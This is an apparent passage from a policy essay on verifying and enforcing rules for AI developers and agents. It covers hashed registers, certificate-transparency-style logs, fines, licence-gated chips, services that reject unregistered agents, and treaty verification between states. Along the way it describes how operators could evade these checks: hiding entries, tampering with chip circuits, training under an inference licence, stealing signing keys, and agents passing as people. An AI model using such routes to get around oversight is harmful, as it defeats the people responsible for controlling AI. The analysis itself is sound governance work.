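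An intruder or a dishonest official would get only hashes and filing times from this register. But the keeper can't search the entries either. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both filed the same network name with different random numbers, the keeper couldn't have matched the two hashes.

The verifier also depends on the operator to produce entries on request. If 0.1% of the entries would reveal violations, a verifier who challenged 3,200 at random would expect to pick about three of them, and the operator could claim that a broken disk had destroyed those three files. The law therefore has to treat failure to open an entry as a violation in itself.

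The keeper could regain some of its abilities if operators filed a few fields in usable form. Operators could file total chip-hours openly. For names and addresses, a separate body could hold a secret key that turns each one into a code. The same name would always produce the same code, so the keeper could match records, but nobody without the key could check guesses at a name against the codes. The CAT's customer identifiers serve much the same purpose.

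| What the keeper holds | Adding up split work | Matching two parties' records | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full entries | Yes | Yes | Everything |
| Hashes only | No | Only after the operators open them | The number and timing of entries |
| Hashes, open totals and coded identifiers | Yes, if providers use the same code for a customer | Yes, if both recorded the same identifier | Each operator's totals and a coded map of its contacts |

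The last option seems best for commercial operators, although a map of contacts can reveal a lot even when it is in code, and the secret key would be worth stealing. None of the three options would make an operator file an entry.

### Why website certificates end up in public logs

A website's certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site, such as a bank's, and not a fake. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers later designed Certificate Transparency to make such certificates hard to keep secret.

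Under this system, the authority sends a new certificate to several public logs run by different organisations, and each log's server returns a signed promise to list it. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a certificate that has too few of these promises. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

No central body has to hold the whole record, because anyone can read all the logs and combine them. AI developers couldn't publish their entries this way, but they could publish hashes of them.

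The system is a better model for getting operators to file records than for deciding who should hold them. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but those browsers won't accept it, so there is little point in hiding it. A false certificate that is logged will work until somebody notices it and gets it revoked. Compulsory logging therefore prevents some omissions but doesn't ensure that the entries are true.

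### What fines can reach

Developers are fined only for omissions that someone discovers. If the chance of discovery is 10%, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation costs a dishonest developer $100,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the tens of millions spent on a training run. At the same chance of discovery, the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would cost a company with a turnover of €20 billion an average of €60 million, which might deter it.

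McKernon and colleagues mention a much larger penalty, the $4.3 billion Volkswagen had to pay for installing software to cheat on emissions tests. The cheating went on for years before tests by outsiders exposed it.

Penalties work better when the failure is obvious, such as a missed deadline. The exchanges repeatedly missed deadlines for building the CAT until 2020, when the SEC ruled that they would lose the right to recover expenses from brokers if they delayed further. They say they met the next three deadlines, but they finished the last stage 18 months late, which cost them $327 million. In August 2026 they asked the SEC to let them recover $261 million of it.

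McKernon and colleagues would rely less on fines than on requiring customers to check that a model is registered, much as American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before supplying a controlled drug. This would need fewer government inspectors, but it would work best between businesses, because prosecuting members of the public for using an unregistered chatbot would waste resources.

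Heim and colleagues warn that if cloud companies cut off developers that break the rules, those developers might move to countries with less oversight. Neither method affects a developer that owns its chips and keeps its model to itself.

### Chips that need a licence

A chip that runs only with a current licence would affect that developer too. In one design Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip block essential functions until they receive a valid licence. Each circuit generates a random number, and the licensing body signs a licence for that number, so an old licence won't work again. Each licence allows a certain amount of computing, and the owner needs a new licence once the chip has used it up.

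An unregistered chip would soon be useless, and the licensing body would know how much computing it had authorised for each owner, but not what the chips did. An operator could get a licence for inference and train a model instead, so the verifier would still need to check what the chips were used for.

Ten thousand of the circuits, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would add less than 0.5% to an H100's transistor count. But this is still a design, and Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototypes of on-chip controls exist. A cheaper version could use the H100's existing counters, but these are easier to tamper with because the chip's own software can reach them. A third design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would reduce speed by an unknown amount. Ansari quotes an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that sufficiently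 wide deployment would take another four. On that estimate, licensing would not be widespread until about 2032 even if work began now, and older chips would run without it.

Whoever issues the licences could shut down a hospital's computers or a political opponent's, and a fault in the licensing system could have the same effect. Longer licences would limit the damage from a fault, but they would also give a dishonest operator more time before its licence expired. Anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

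### Services that refuse unregistered agents

Online services could impose a similar condition on agents. For example, a bank could ask an agent for signed proof of registration before accepting a payment. The bank could check the signature itself, as a browser does with certificates, so the register's keeper wouldn't learn which services the agent used.

Services could also apply the condition to individual actions. In the example of the March emails, the mail gateway could reject any message without a receipt for a filed approval. An email with no approval on file would then never leave the firm, and the verifier wouldn't have to search for it afterwards. For mail that passes through the gateway, this protects better against omissions than any later check of the log. But the firm's mail would stop whenever the register was unavailable.

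The signatures and receipts need no new technology, but an agent that uses its owner's login could still pass for a person. A service could demand proof of identity from everyone, but then people could no longer use it anonymously. A mistaken or malicious removal from the register could also lock someone's agent out of every service. It would be sensible to start with agents that make payments or change official records, where services already check identities, and leave ordinary browsing alone.

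### When the operator is a state

No regulator can fine a state, and a state is unlikely to send its full records to a body that a rival might influence. Filing hashes suits this case better, because each state could keep its own records and give the other only the hashes, which would commit it to those records without revealing them. The secure facility is harder to arrange, since neither state would trust machines the other had built.

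A state can also refuse to open an entry. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or define it as a violation itself. Under either rule, other states would still have to decide how to respond.

States might file because they get something in return, most obviously the other side's filings. Baker and colleagues also argue that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace sweeping export bans, so a country that accepted checks might be able to buy chips it can't get now.

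It is difficult to decide who should sign the licences for licensed chips. Requiring both American and Chinese signatures would let either government halt the other's computing, while requiring only one would let each government license its own chips. A neutral body could hold a third signature, with any two enough to issue a licence, but most decisions would then depend on that body, and both governments would have to trust it.

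A state could also take its chips apart to disable the circuits. Ansari thinks nobody can make tampering impossible, so the realistic standard is to make it evident, as the IAEA does. States can demand licensing circuits only while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, because a state that can make its own can leave the circuits out. Ansari estimates that developing and deploying the circuits could take about as long as that concentration of production lasts.
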